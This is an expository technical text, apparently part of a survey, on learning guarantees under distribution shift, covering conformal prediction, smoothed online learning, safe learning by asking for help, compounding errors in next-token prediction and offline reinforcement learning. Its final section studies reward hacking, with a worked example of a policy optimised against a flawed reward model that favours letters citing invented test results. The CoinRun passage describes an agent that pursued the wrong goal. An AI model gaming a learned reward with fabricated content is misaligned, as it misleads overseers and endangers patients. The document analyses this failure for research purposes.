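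A model's confidence can be wrong in its size or in how it ranks predictions. In the engineering tests, the ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough. Deployment labels could correct that. A model that is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers is harder to repair. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix such ranking errors. If a wrong prediction has 90% confidence and a right one 80%, lowering them to 70% and 60% keeps them in the same order, so any threshold that removes the wrong prediction also removes the right one.

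One way to detect a classifier's errors is to test whether its prediction survives small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that this test detected errors on clean images less well than softmax confidence and took 8 to 15 times as much computation for one group of networks. It helped on images corrupted by noise, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift that the detector had not seen. Abstention based on these scores has no guarantee under an arbitrary shift, unlike the certified refusals of PQ and TDS learning.

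### How many labels would settle the question

Labels for a random sample of deployment cases make all these assumptions unnecessary. If the error rate is p, then n labels determine it to within about

±1.96 · √[ p(1 − p)/n ]

with 95% confidence. For an error rate near 10%, 400 labels give a margin of 2.9 points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,500.

The same formula can convert the error of a label-free estimate into an equivalent number of random labels. Thresholded confidence was off by 6.7 points on average in the tests by Rosenfeld and Garg. About 35 random labels would do at least as well, whatever the true error rate. Agreement between networks is much more accurate when it works. At a 10% error rate, an average error of 1.3 points is equivalent to about 340 labels. On Camelyon17, agreement did no better than about 50 labels would. Most organisations that can deploy a classifier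 can obtain 50 labels, so they should rarely rely on an unlabelled estimate alone.

Unlabelled data can still help decide which cases to label. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two yes-or-no classifiers that disagree on 10% of patients. With 400 random labels, it could estimate the difference between their error rates to within about 3 percentage points. If it instead labels 400 patients drawn at random from those on whom the classifiers disagree, the margin falls to about 1 point, because exactly one classifier is right about each of them. Finding 400 such patients would take about 4,000 unlabelled records.

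Measuring rare errors, or errors in small groups, takes more labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the hospital needs about 300 labelled patients on whom the classifier makes no mistakes. If 10% of the new patients come from the maternity ward, a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 of them. If the classifier errs on 20% of the ward's patients, 40 labels give an estimate of that rate only to within about 12 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take nearly 700 labels from the ward.

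## Guarantees for data that change over time

Labels from this month's patients show the classifier's current accuracy. If the patients keep changing, the hospital needs a guarantee for a whole sequence, in which each patient may come from a different distribution. Online learning studies this problem. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best fixed model in the class would have made on the same sequence. If regret grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks to zero.

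### Between i.i.d. and adversarial sequences

Suppose a patient is urgent when a blood measurement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds an unknown cut-off. If the measurements are i.i.d., this is one of the easiest learning problems. The learner can put its own cut-off anywhere between the highest non-urgent measurement and the lowest urgent one seen so far, and it will make fewer than 20 mistakes on average over 10,000 patients.

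An adversary who picks the measurements can make the same problem impossible to learn. The first measurement is 0.5, and the adversary tosses a coin to choose the label. If the label is "urgent", the cut-off must lie below 0.5, so the next measurement is 0.25. Otherwise it is 0.75. The adversary keeps picking the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still be and tossing a coin for the label. Any learner is wrong about half the time, or 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, yet some cut-off classifies every patient correctly. The Littlestone dimension of a class measures how many rounds an adversary can continue this way. It is infinite for cut-offs on a line, although their VC dimension is only 1.

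By round 50, this adversary must place a measurement within about 10⁻¹⁵ of the cut-off. No laboratory measures blood that precisely, and only a deliberate opponent would keep producing measurements so close to the cut-off.

Smoothed online learning rules out this kind of precision. A sequence is σ-smooth if, given everything that has happened so far, the density of the next input satisfies

p_t(x) ≤ μ(x)/σ

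for some fixed distribution μ, the base measure. The cap 1/σ plays the same role as C, the largest density ratio. With σ = 1, the inputs are i.i.d. draws from μ. With σ = 0.01, the next patient's measurement could come entirely from any 1% of the base population, and which 1% may depend on the classifier's earlier predictions. The definition does not restrict the labels at all. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) notes that weaker limits, such as one on an f-divergence, can replace the cap on the density.

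Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that a class of VC dimension d then has regret of order

√( T · d · ln(1/σ) ) + d · ln(T/σ),

up to smaller logarithmic factors. For d = 1, T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the main term is about 215, or 2% of the rounds. The more detailed version of their theorem has ln(T/(dσ)) under the root, which gives about 370. They also show that for some classes no algorithm can do much better.

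σ has little effect. Reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the figure from 215 to only 372, whereas the density-ratio bound would grow by a factor of 10,000. The learner can tolerate a small σ because it keeps receiving labels from the changed distribution.

### Hiding the sequence among uniform points

The usual theorems about independent samples do not apply in the proof because the inputs depend on each other and on the learner's past behaviour. Haghtalab et al. instead use a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that they can be compared. The argument below uses the blood measurement, with a uniform base measure and σ = 0.01.

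1. Replace the infinitely many cut-offs with a grid of a million. Run Hedge, a standard algorithm that keeps a weight for each cut-off, lowers the weight after each mistake, and follows a cut-off chosen at random according to the weights. Its regret against the best cut-off on the grid is at most √(T · ln(1,000,000) / 2), or 263.
2. The best cut-off overall lies in a gap between two neighbouring grid points. Rounding it to the grid changes the prediction only for measurements in that gap, so the remaining task is to show that no gap receives many measurements.
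3. In each round, draw 1,500 independent uniform points. Suppose the next measurement is equally likely to be anywhere in some set S that covers at least 1% of the line. (Every smooth distribution is a mixture of such cases.) Let the measurement be a random one of the points that landed in S. It then has the right distribution. The chance that all 1,500 points miss S is 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰, and the chance that this happens in any of the 10,000 rounds is about 0.3%.
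4. The 10,000 measurements are therefore almost certainly among 15 million independent uniform points, however the sets S depended on the past. A gap holds 15 of those points on average, and the fullest gap almost certainly holds fewer than 45.

The total regret is at most about 263 + 45, or roughly 310, apart from the small chance that the coupling fails.

Low regret does not always mean few mistakes, because regret is measured against a single fixed cut-off. Suppose the measurements are spread evenly and the hospital revises its rules halfway through, moving the correct cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7. Any fixed cut-off is then wrong for at least 20% of patients. A learner with a regret of 215 could make about 2,200 mistakes and still satisfy the theorem.

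### The cost of efficient computation

Hedge has to update a weight for every model on the grid. For a class of VC dimension 10, with the same T and σ, the grid in the general proof can have more than 10⁵⁶ models. Researchers therefore look for algorithms that only need to solve ERM problems, which standard software often does well in practice. Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that, without smoothness, fast ERM does not in general make online learning tractable, even for finite classes.

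ERM by itself can also fail, even when every patient has the same record. It then predicts whichever label has been more common so far. If the labels alternate, starting with "urgent", and ERM breaks ties by predicting "not urgent", it is wrong every time, while always predicting the same label is wrong only half the time.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) gave efficient algorithms for smoothed sequences, but the learner has to know the base measure. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm codes the labels as −1 and +1, adds fresh normal noise to every past label before each round, and fits the noisy labels by ERM. In the alternating example, the noise soon swamps the lead of either label, so the learner is wrong about half the time,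 like the constant prediction. The algorithm does not need to know μ, σ or T, and its regret is of order

d · √(T/σ).

With d = 1, T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, this bound is 1,000, compared with 215 for Hedge. With σ = 0.000001 it is 100,000, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Most of the gap from Hedge comes from not knowing the base measure, since Voitovych and colleagues note that without that knowledge, even a slow algorithm could improve the bound by a factor of only √d. For regression with arbitrary labels, *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) reports that nobody knows whether one algorithm can be both fast and statistically optimal, even when the inputs are i.i.d.

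### Prediction intervals under a known shift

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a stated coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value. Suppose a model predicts how long each hospital patient will stay. The analyst computes its absolute errors on 99 held-out patients and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time, even if the model is incorrect.

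Under covariate shift, the 100 places are no longer equally likely. Given the 100 patients but not which of them is new, the probability that patient i is the new one is proportional to the density ratio w(xᵢ). Weighted conformal prediction, which *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) traces to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, uses these probabilities as weights:

weight of held-out error i = w(xᵢ) / [ w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new) ].

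The method assigns the new patient's share of the weight to an infinite error, because that patient's true error is not yet known. The margin is the smallest value for which errors up to that size have a total weight at least equal to the desired coverage.

Suppose a margin of three days misses 5% of stays in group A and 20% in group B. It covers 92% of stays with the training mix but only 84.5% with the deployment mix. The weighted version counts each error in group B about nine times as heavily as one in group A, so it widens the margin until coverage in deployment is back to 92%.

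If the new patient is of a kind much more common in deployment than in the held-out data, the interval may become infinitely wide. When the held-out weights add up to 100 and the new patient's weight is 10, the infinite error has 9.1% of the total weight, which is more than the 8% of misses the hospital allows. The guarantee also requires the true density ratio and an unchanged P(y|x). It is an average over all patients, so coverage can still be lower in group B than in group A.

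### Adjusting intervals as the data drift

With gradual drift, nobody knows the density ratio for the next patient. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method that needs only a record of hits and misses in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It aims for a miss rate α but builds each interval for a working rate α_t, which it updates after every patient:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

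where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working rate by 1.8 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises the rate by 0.2 points.

The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data. If α_t falls below zero, the interval covers every possible value, so the next result is a hit and α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty, and α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds, everything cancels except the first and last values:

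γ · Σ(α − err_t) = α_{T+1} − α₁,

so the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

[ max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ] / (γT).

If the working rate starts at 10%, this is 0.46 percentage points after 10,000 patients.

However, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. If a fifth of patients arrive at night, the intervals could miss half of them and none of the daytime patients, and the overall miss rate would still be 10%. A useless procedure that gives nine of every ten patients an infinite interval and the tenth an empty one would also meet the target. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. An analyst can therefore retrain the model or recompute old errors without losing the guarantee, but for the same reason the guarantee does not show that the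 intervals are informative.

*Green SARC* (2026) applied the method to a system that predicts and limits the cost of AI agents. A fixed margin set on short conversations gave 98.8% coverage on long ones, against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. With γ = 0.02, the adaptive update brought coverage to 90.0%. Over the 29,314 deployment examples, the formula alone keeps average coverage within 0.2 points of the target, so a result this close was to be expected.

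Guaranteeing coverage over short periods requires more assumptions. The original method has a bound for short periods, but it assumes that the analyst knows the size of the shift, that the data follow a hidden Markov model, and that the prediction model stays fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that drops these assumptions and adapts as the size of the shift changes. It bounds how far the working rate differs from the ideal one over a period. To turn this into a bound on coverage, the analyst has to assume that coverage varies smoothly with the working rate.

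A large γ lets the method react quickly but makes the intervals jump about. If the steps shrink over time, the margin can settle on the right value when the data are i.i.d., and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* notes that suitable shrinking steps also preserve the long-run guarantee when the errors are bounded. But once the steps are small, the learner reacts slowly to a shift.

### Models that describe only part of the environment

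A learner that acts also affects which data it sees. If it sends a patient to one clinic, it does not find out what would have happened at another. A Bayesian learner can handle this if one of its hypotheses describes the environment correctly, but none is likely to when the environment includes people or other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, so if one player's assumption is right, the other's may be wrong.

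Agnostic guarantees are also hard to get here. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, tries to avoid both problems by using incomplete hypotheses. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a response to the failure of Bayesian methods when no hypothesis is true. For each action, a hypothesis specifies a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment can pick a different member of the set each time, and its choice can depend on everything the learner has done. A hypothesis M is true if the environment never leaves its sets. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set,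 and regret is

T · (value of the best action under M) − (expected total reward).

Suppose that, under M, clinic 1 treats at least 70% of referred patients the same day and clinic 2 at least 50%. The best action is to refer patients to clinic 1, which has a value of 0.7. A learner with a regret of 500 over 10,000 patients gets at least 6,500 of them treated the same day on average, however the clinics behave within those limits.

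This benchmark is much weaker than the best action in hindsight. If clinic 2 treats 95% of patients, a learner that never tries it has no regret against M. But the class may also contain the hypothesis that clinic 2 treats at least 90%, which is also true. A learner with low regret against every true hypothesis must then achieve nearly 90%. The guarantee is therefore as good as the most favourable true hypothesis in the class.

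Appel and Kosoy prove such guarantees with a two-part algorithm. The first part makes forecasts and works like a prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside the hypothesis's sets. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep gaining wealth. This can't continue when the total is fixed, so the forecasts must come close to that hypothesis's sets. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the squared errors sum to at most about 12, however many rounds there are. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. The second part chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart.

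For robust linear bandits, in which linear equations define each hypothesis's sets, the regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions per state, it is of order

H · √(S³ · A · T),

where T is now the number of episodes and the rewards are scaled so that an episode is worth at most about 1. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the bound guarantees nothing until about half a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match, and their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

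Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T for a special case of robust linear bandits. In this case, the actions and outcomes lie in balls, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations that depend on the action. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner repeats one action for n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of actions and outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges it whenever an average falls outside. This version has regret of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) for the best n. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small extensions of the special case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for the general problem is unlikely.

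There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for implemented agents in the worst case, which they optimise for. The approach still requires at least one hypothesis to be true, though only as a partial description. If a hypothesis is loose enough to be safely true, its worst-case value may be so low that matching it is worthless.

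### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Infra-Bayesian guarantees, like classical ones, assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose one of two actions in the first round. One leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and nothing indicates which is which. No learner can have low regret both in the environment where the first action is the good one and in the environment where the second is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls this a trap and says that infra-Bayesianism is not meant to address it.

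Low average regret does not ensure safety, even when each mistake is only slightly dangerous. A learner that makes 215 mistakes in 10,000 rounds errs in about 2% of them. If each mistake has a 1% chance of killing a patient, the chance that nobody dies is 0.99²¹⁵, or about 12%. As the number of rounds T grows, the average regret falls towards zero, but the total number of mistakes keeps rising, so the chance that nobody dies also falls towards zero.

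Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the agent ask a mentor for the right action for the current input. The agent tries to maximise the probability that no catastrophe ever happens, which is the product of the probabilities of getting through each round safely. The agent should also need the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. They assume local generalization, meaning that copying the mentor's action from an earlier input raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

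This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has no information about at least 90% of the sections, so it must guess there and picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in general that if the share of rounds with questions shrinks to zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

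The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online, either because its Littlestone dimension is finite or because its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are σ-smooth. The agent asks the mentor what to do in a small, random share of rounds and learns the policy from the answers, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

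Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gave a more general proof that works with a range of learning algorithms. Their agent asks fewer questions than the 2024 agent, but its total risk shrinks more slowly as T grows. For inputs with n features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, each adding a risk of at most T^(−1/(n+1)). With one feature and 100 million rounds, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of 1%, and the agent asks in about 1% of rounds. With ten features, the total risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both rise to 43%, so the guarantee is of little use.

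They extended the result to agents whose actions affect their future situation and that also have to earn reward. Some earlier work judged an agent only on the states it reached, so an agent that had fallen into a trap could count as optimal from then on. They instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state, let each follow its own path, and define regret as the difference between their total rewards. Since an agent that falls into a trap can lose at most the reward of all T rounds, the regret is at most about T times the total risk, and this product grows more slowly than T. This was apparently the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

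The agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the proofs assume it can do this by measuring distances perfectly. Plaut and his co-authors compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. A hospital would also need a distance measure that reflects medical risk. Two patients with nearly the same measurements may need opposite treatments if one has the unrecorded heart condition, which violates the assumption of local generalization. Without that assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with smooth inputs and a class of finite VC dimension.

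Experiments suggest that the detection problem is serious. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes tests on the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent collected it there about 95% of the time, but when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. For deciding when to ask for help, several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs were no better than choosing levels at random. Asking when the agent's confidence was low worked better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which makes help more likely the longer the agent goes without finding the coin. Plaut points out that the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in this game. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help could arrive too late.

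## Errors that build up in generated text and sequences of actions

When the CoinRun agent ran to the wrong wall, its own actions determined what it saw next. A language model's output similarly affects its later inputs, because the model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predicts each token from the ones before it. In training, the earlier tokens come from text somebody else wrote, but in use the model wrote them itself. The deployment distribution Q therefore depends on the model, and one mistake can lead to inputs unlike any in the training data.

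Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write discharge letters, and the model errs on 0.1% of tokens when the preceding text comes from a real letter. If it never recovers from its first mistake, about 5% of the tokens in 100-token letters and about 37% of those in 1,000-token letters come at or after a mistake. Assuming that the model never recovers is pessimistic, but some researchers have speculated that this compounding is a fundamental limit on models that write one token at a time. Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that a correct model class avoids the problem, and they study what happens when the class is wrong.

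### Long sequences with a correct model class

They compare the distributions of whole sequences. Let π(s) be the probability that a model produces the sequence s, here a patient's record followed by a letter, and let π*(s) be the probability of s among real letters. The squared Hellinger distance is

D²(π, π*) = Σ (√π(s) − √π*(s))², summed over all sequences s.

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Because π(s) describes letters that the model writes from its own earlier tokens, the distance includes the effect of any drift. If someone grades letters from 0 to 1 by any standard, the model's letters will score on average at most D below real ones.

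Next-token prediction usually means choosing the model with the lowest total log loss over all tokens. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the letter, so this is maximum likelihood for whole letters. If the class H contains π*, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n training letters,

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 2 · ln(|H|/δ) / n.

The proof is short:

1. For any model π, the average of √(π(s)/π*(s)) over real letters is 1 − D²/2.
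2. For n independent letters, the product of these square roots therefore has a mean of (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2).
3. If π made the training letters at least as probable as π* did, the product would be at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−nD²/2), which is less than δ/|H| if D² exceeds the bound.
4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that far from π* has a lower likelihood than π*. Maximum likelihood can't choose any of them, because π* is also in the class.

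The length of the letters does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 letters and 95% confidence, D² is at most 0.002, so the average grade falls by at most 4.5 percentage points, whether the letters have 100 tokens or 1,000. Longer letters give the model more chances to go wrong, but they also provide more tokens to learn from. This assumes that the class stays the same size as the letters get longer. If every position had its own parameters, ln|H| would grow in proportion to the length.

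### Why length matters when the class is wrong

Step 4 fails if π* is not in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can then yield a model whose squared distance from π* is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. If the best model's squared distance is 0.001, the yielded model's can be of order 0.1 for 100 tokens and of order 1 for 1,000.

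In a variant of their example, the patient's record fully determines the correct letter, and one letter in 2,000 is in Spanish. The class contains two models. The first writes perfect English letters but gives each correct Spanish token a probability of only 10%. The second writes perfect Spanish letters but sometimes writes the wrong dose, which is a single token, in English letters.

| Length of letter | Log loss per letter, first model | English letters with a wrong dose, second model | Log loss per letter, second model | D², first model | D², second model |
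|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.115 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.15 | 67% | 1.10 | 0.001 | 0.84 |

With enough data, next-token prediction selects the second model in both rows. The hospital would then get the wrong dose in a tenth or two-thirds of its English letters, depending on the row, even though an available model spoils only one letter in 2,000.

In this example, a wrong dose does not cause further mistakes. Length still does harm, because it changes which model the training procedure selects. A spoiled Spanish letter is one failure for the hospital, but the log loss penalizes it once per token, a hundred or a thousand times. If the first model gave some Spanish token a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite. A single Spanish letter in the training data could then make the procedure select almost any other model, however bad.

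### How much a better algorithm can help

An algorithm has approximation factor K if, with enough data, it chooses a model whose squared distance is at most K times the smallest in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how small K can be for letters of T tokens.

With unlimited computation, K can be a constant that does not depend on T. The method is the ρ-estimator, which Baraud and Birgé developed with Sart for general statistical problems. It compares every pair of models f and g, and scores each training letter s by

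(√g(s) − √f(s)) / (√g(s) + √f(s)).

Each letter's score is between −1 and 1, however long the letter is. The algorithm picks the model whose average score against its strongest rival is lowest. In the example with 100-token letters, each Spanish letter adds about 1 to the first model's total score, and each English letter adds 0.026 to the second model's. Only one letter in 2,000 is Spanish, so the first model has a much lower average and the algorithm picks it. Like disagreement-based regression, this search over pairs of models is impractical for large networks.

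The log loss is much easier to minimise, but its factor is of order T · ln W / δ, where W is the largest ratio between a token's real probability and the probability a model assigns it. In the example, W is 10. The 1/δ comes from unlucky samples. Suppose only one letter in 20,000 is in Spanish, and the hospital trains on 1,000 letters of 100 tokens each. The sample then has a 5% chance of containing a Spanish letter. If it does, that letter alone adds 230 to the first model's total loss, while the second model's total is about 105. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the second model, although the first is a thousand times closer to the truth in squared distance.

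Rohatgi and colleagues remove the 1/δ by training models on separate parts of the data, then using the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among them. For 95% confidence this takes about four models, so comparing every pair is quick. When the aim is to copy a larger model whose token probabilities are available, they can also remove W by mixing a tiny share of the larger model's probability into each candidate's before taking the logarithm. The remaining factor is T, up to logarithmic terms.

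They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it must choose its model for each position before looking at later positions. Even if such a method knows the true distribution up to the current position exactly, its factor is at least proportional to T in the worst case. When positions share no parameters, this result applies to every loss that is a sum over tokens. But in the proof's example, the best model's squared distance is 2^(−T), or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 tokens, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The theorem therefore limits the factor such methods can guarantee, but doesn't show that they do noticeable harm. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger example as an open problem. The bilingual letters are better evidence of a practical risk, though only for the log loss.

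Algorithms that use whole sequences avoid this barrier but face a computational one. Rohatgi and colleagues study models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, much as the last layer of a language model does. They assume that it is hard to find a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows like a power of ln T. The result does not rule out a factor such as √T, and it does not apply when the learner has access to the token probabilities of the model it is copying.

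For sequences of zeros and ones, one algorithm gains accuracy by using more computation. It learns the sequence in blocks of k tokens and applies a version of the ρ-estimator to each block. A sequence that is wrong throughout then counts about T/k times, so the factor falls to order T/k. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the data it needs grows extremely fast as k increases. For blocks of ten tokens, the formula gives more than 10³³ training sequences, ignoring constants.

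All of these guarantees need some model in the class to be close to the truth over whole sequences, which is a strong assumption for language models. If a model's squared distance from the truth is 0.01 at every token, it is 1.99 over 1,000 tokens, almost the maximum of 2. Even a guarantee with a factor of 1 would then allow almost any error. Rohatgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether this measure of misspecification is meaningful for training on text at scale.

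### Imitating an expert

Most of these results also hold for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Actions replace tokens, and next-token prediction becomes behaviour cloning, which fits a model of the expert's action in each situation. In a typical failure, a self-driving car drifts slightly from the middle of the road into positions the human driver was never in.

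Here the model class is often wrong because the expert has information that the learner lacks. Suppose a doctor orders tests partly because of how ill a patient looks, which the hospital's records don't include. No model that uses only the records can reproduce the doctor's decisions, however many decisions it learns from. If earlier decisions reveal something about how the patient looked, a model that uses only the latest record also misses that information.

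One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert say what to do in the situations that result. Rohatgi and colleagues cite several experiments in which this reduced compounding errors. But their barrier also applies to some interactive methods, including one that trains a separate policy for each step in turn, and they leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

### Which records make amplification avoidable

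Imitation learning aims only to match an expert, while reinforcement learning aims to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest total reward. Offline reinforcement learning does this using only existing records. For example, each hospital record might hold a patient's state s, the treatment a, a reward r between 0 and 1 based on the result, and the patient's next state s′. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.9 the total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

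The learner fits a function f(s, a) that predicts the total reward from giving treatment a now and choosing the best treatments afterwards. Its regression target is

r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′, a′).

The target contains f, so an error in f at later states carries over to earlier ones. The chosen policy will also lead to different states from those in the records, so the inputs will shift.

Amortila and colleagues assume that the class is nearly correct. For each f in the class, some member must be within ε of the expected target at every state and action, and at least one f must be that close to its own target. They also assume concentrability, which means that no policy the class can produce reaches any combination of state and action more than C times as often as the data do. They then add the filter from disagreement-based regression to a standard algorithm, and prove that the learned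 policy's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

ε/(1 − γ) + √( C · ln(|H|/δ) / n ) / (1 − γ).

The first term is √C times as large for the standard algorithm as for the new one. If ε = 0.01 and C = 100, then, ignoring constants, the standard algorithm would have a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10 even with unlimited data, and the new one would have a shortfall of 0.1. The second term still contains C. With 1,000 candidate functions and 95% confidence, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10 million records.

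Concentrability is hard to satisfy when decisions are made in sequence. If doctors choose a certain treatment at 10% of visits, independently each time, only one patient in 100,000 receives it at five visits in a row. A candidate policy that always chooses the treatment would give it to every patient at all five visits, so C can be as high as 100,000 if the patient's state includes this history.

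A weaker condition concerns prediction errors instead of states. It uses the mean squared gap between a function and the closest approximation to its target. The Bellman transfer coefficient limits how many times larger this gap can be under any candidate policy than in the data. It can be finite even if a policy reaches states that never occur in the data, because in a simple class of functions, the values at some states give information about the values at others. But Amortila and colleagues point out that an error of order √C · ε is then unavoidable, where C is now this coefficient. This follows from an extension of earlier lower bounds.

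An example with a single decision shows why. Suppose the model predicts that a drug's benefit is proportional to the dose and, with the right slope, is within 0.05 of the true benefit at every dose. The records contain only one-unit doses, with an average benefit of 0.05. The right slope could be 0, with no benefit at ten units, or 0.1, with a benefit of 1 at ten units. Both slopes fit the records equally well, so any prediction for ten units is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. That is ten times the model's error of 0.05, a factor equal to the square root of the transfer coefficient, which is 100 here. If 1% of the records had involved ten-unit doses, concentrability would have held with C = 100, and the hospital could have checked the prediction against those records.

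A similar distinction applies to an agent that collects its own data. Amortila and colleagues prove that such an agent can avoid amplification under coverability. This condition requires only that some distribution over states and actions covers every candidate policy, and the agent doesn't need to know that distribution. Under several weaker conditions stated in terms of prediction errors, no method can avoid amplification with a reasonable amount of data. A table with a separate entry for every state and action would eliminate misspecification, but the data it needs grow with the number of states.

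### Optimising against a learned reward

These theorems assume that the recorded rewards are the ones that matter. For many tasks nobody can write down the right reward, so developers train a reward model on people's ratings and then train a policy to score well on it. AISI describes how a system can score highly on such a proxy without doing what its developers wanted, and asks when this leads to highly undesirable policies. The density-ratio bound partly answers this question.

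Let P be the distribution of the letters that people rated. Suppose the reward model scores 99.9% of them exactly right. The other 0.1% cite invented test results and deserve a score of 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1, which no honest letter gets. The reward model's mean squared error under P is only 0.001.

A simple way to optimise against this reward model is to draw N letters from P and keep the highest-scoring one. This makes no letter more than N times as likely as before, so C is at most N, and at most N × 0.1% of the letters kept are worthless. The actual share is 1 − 0.999^N, the chance that at least one of the N letters is worthless.

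| Letters drawn (N) | Bound on worthless letters | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

A policy that maximised the score without any limit would write only worthless letters, with a perfect average score of 1 and a true quality of 0.

In the triage example, the density-ratio bound was nearly twice the true error. Here it almost equals the true error for N up to 100, because optimisation favours exactly the letters that the reward model overrates. The policy depends on the reward model's errors even though no attacker is involved, so a guarantee has to hold for every Q in the set at once, as it would against an opponent who had seen the model.

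Collecting more held-out ratings from P is an inefficient way to find the problem, because 1,000 of them would cover about one worthless letter, or none if such letters never occurred under P.

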